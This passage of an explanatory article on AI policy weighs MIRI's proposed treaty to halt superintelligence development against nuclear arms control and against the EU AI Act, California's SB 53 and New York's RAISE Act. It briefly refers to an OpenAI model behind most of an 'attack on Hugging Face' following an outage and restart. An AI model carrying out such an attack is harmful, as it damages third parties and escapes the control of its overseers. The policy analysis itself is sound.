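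MIRI has acknowledged that regulators may find this decision difficult. Soares has proposed that people stop trying to build superintelligence from scratch and instead work on making humans smarter, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers. He and Yudkowsky would leave alignment to the smarter humans. This plan would give regulators a clearer standard of success, but it would require a huge research programme of its own.

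### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Yudkowsky and the treaty's drafters are all encouraged by the control of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but they worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb because neither wanted a nuclear war. They also learned to check on each other, and their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras.

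Advanced AI chips also resemble enriched uranium in that few places can produce them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that print their finest patterns. MIRI argues that a treaty could work even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition that controlled the chips, the factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter violations. But China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage depends on China joining.

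The record of nuclear control is less encouraging. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and did the same. The world has survived all four failures, but if the necessity claim is true, it would not survive one superintelligence. An AI treaty modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would therefore need a much better record than the original.

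AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons because training a model becomes three times easier every year and finished models can be copied. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the treaty's training limit in mid-2025, and developers have released many of these for anyone to download.

Another difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, whereas the AI treaty would require the United States and China to give up what their companies are racing to build, along with any profits. Governments also agreed to control nuclear weapons after seeing what one did to Hiroshima, but many politicians doubt that superintelligence is dangerous or even possible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the precedents show such arrangements can be made, not that this one would work.

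### The laws that already exist

Existing laws are much weaker than the treaty. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the treaty would prohibit training.

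Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. It can also make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, which is the closest any of these laws comes to stopping development. But the developer could still train the model elsewhere and use it internally, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

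California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

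These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, but they don't require a company to stop training when it lacks a safeguard. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about the price of 32 H100s. Better algorithms will also weaken the thresholds unless lawmakers update them. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below all three thresholds.

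Reporting rules may still be useful. If the RAISE Act had been in force in July 2026 and the outage at OpenAI had counted as a safety incident, the company's report would have been due around the day it approved the restart. Officials could have asked questions before the attack on Hugging Face. But the Act doesn't require a developer to wait for permission to continue after reporting an incident.

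Cooperation between governments is at an even earlier stage. MIRI imagines that the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and track the chips in their own countries. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between officials and warn each other about major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits that each could verify. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, which are second-stage steps.

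In a memo updated in October, MIRI collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures as evidence that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. These statements commit China to very little. It would mean much more if China or the United States let the other's inspectors count its chips.
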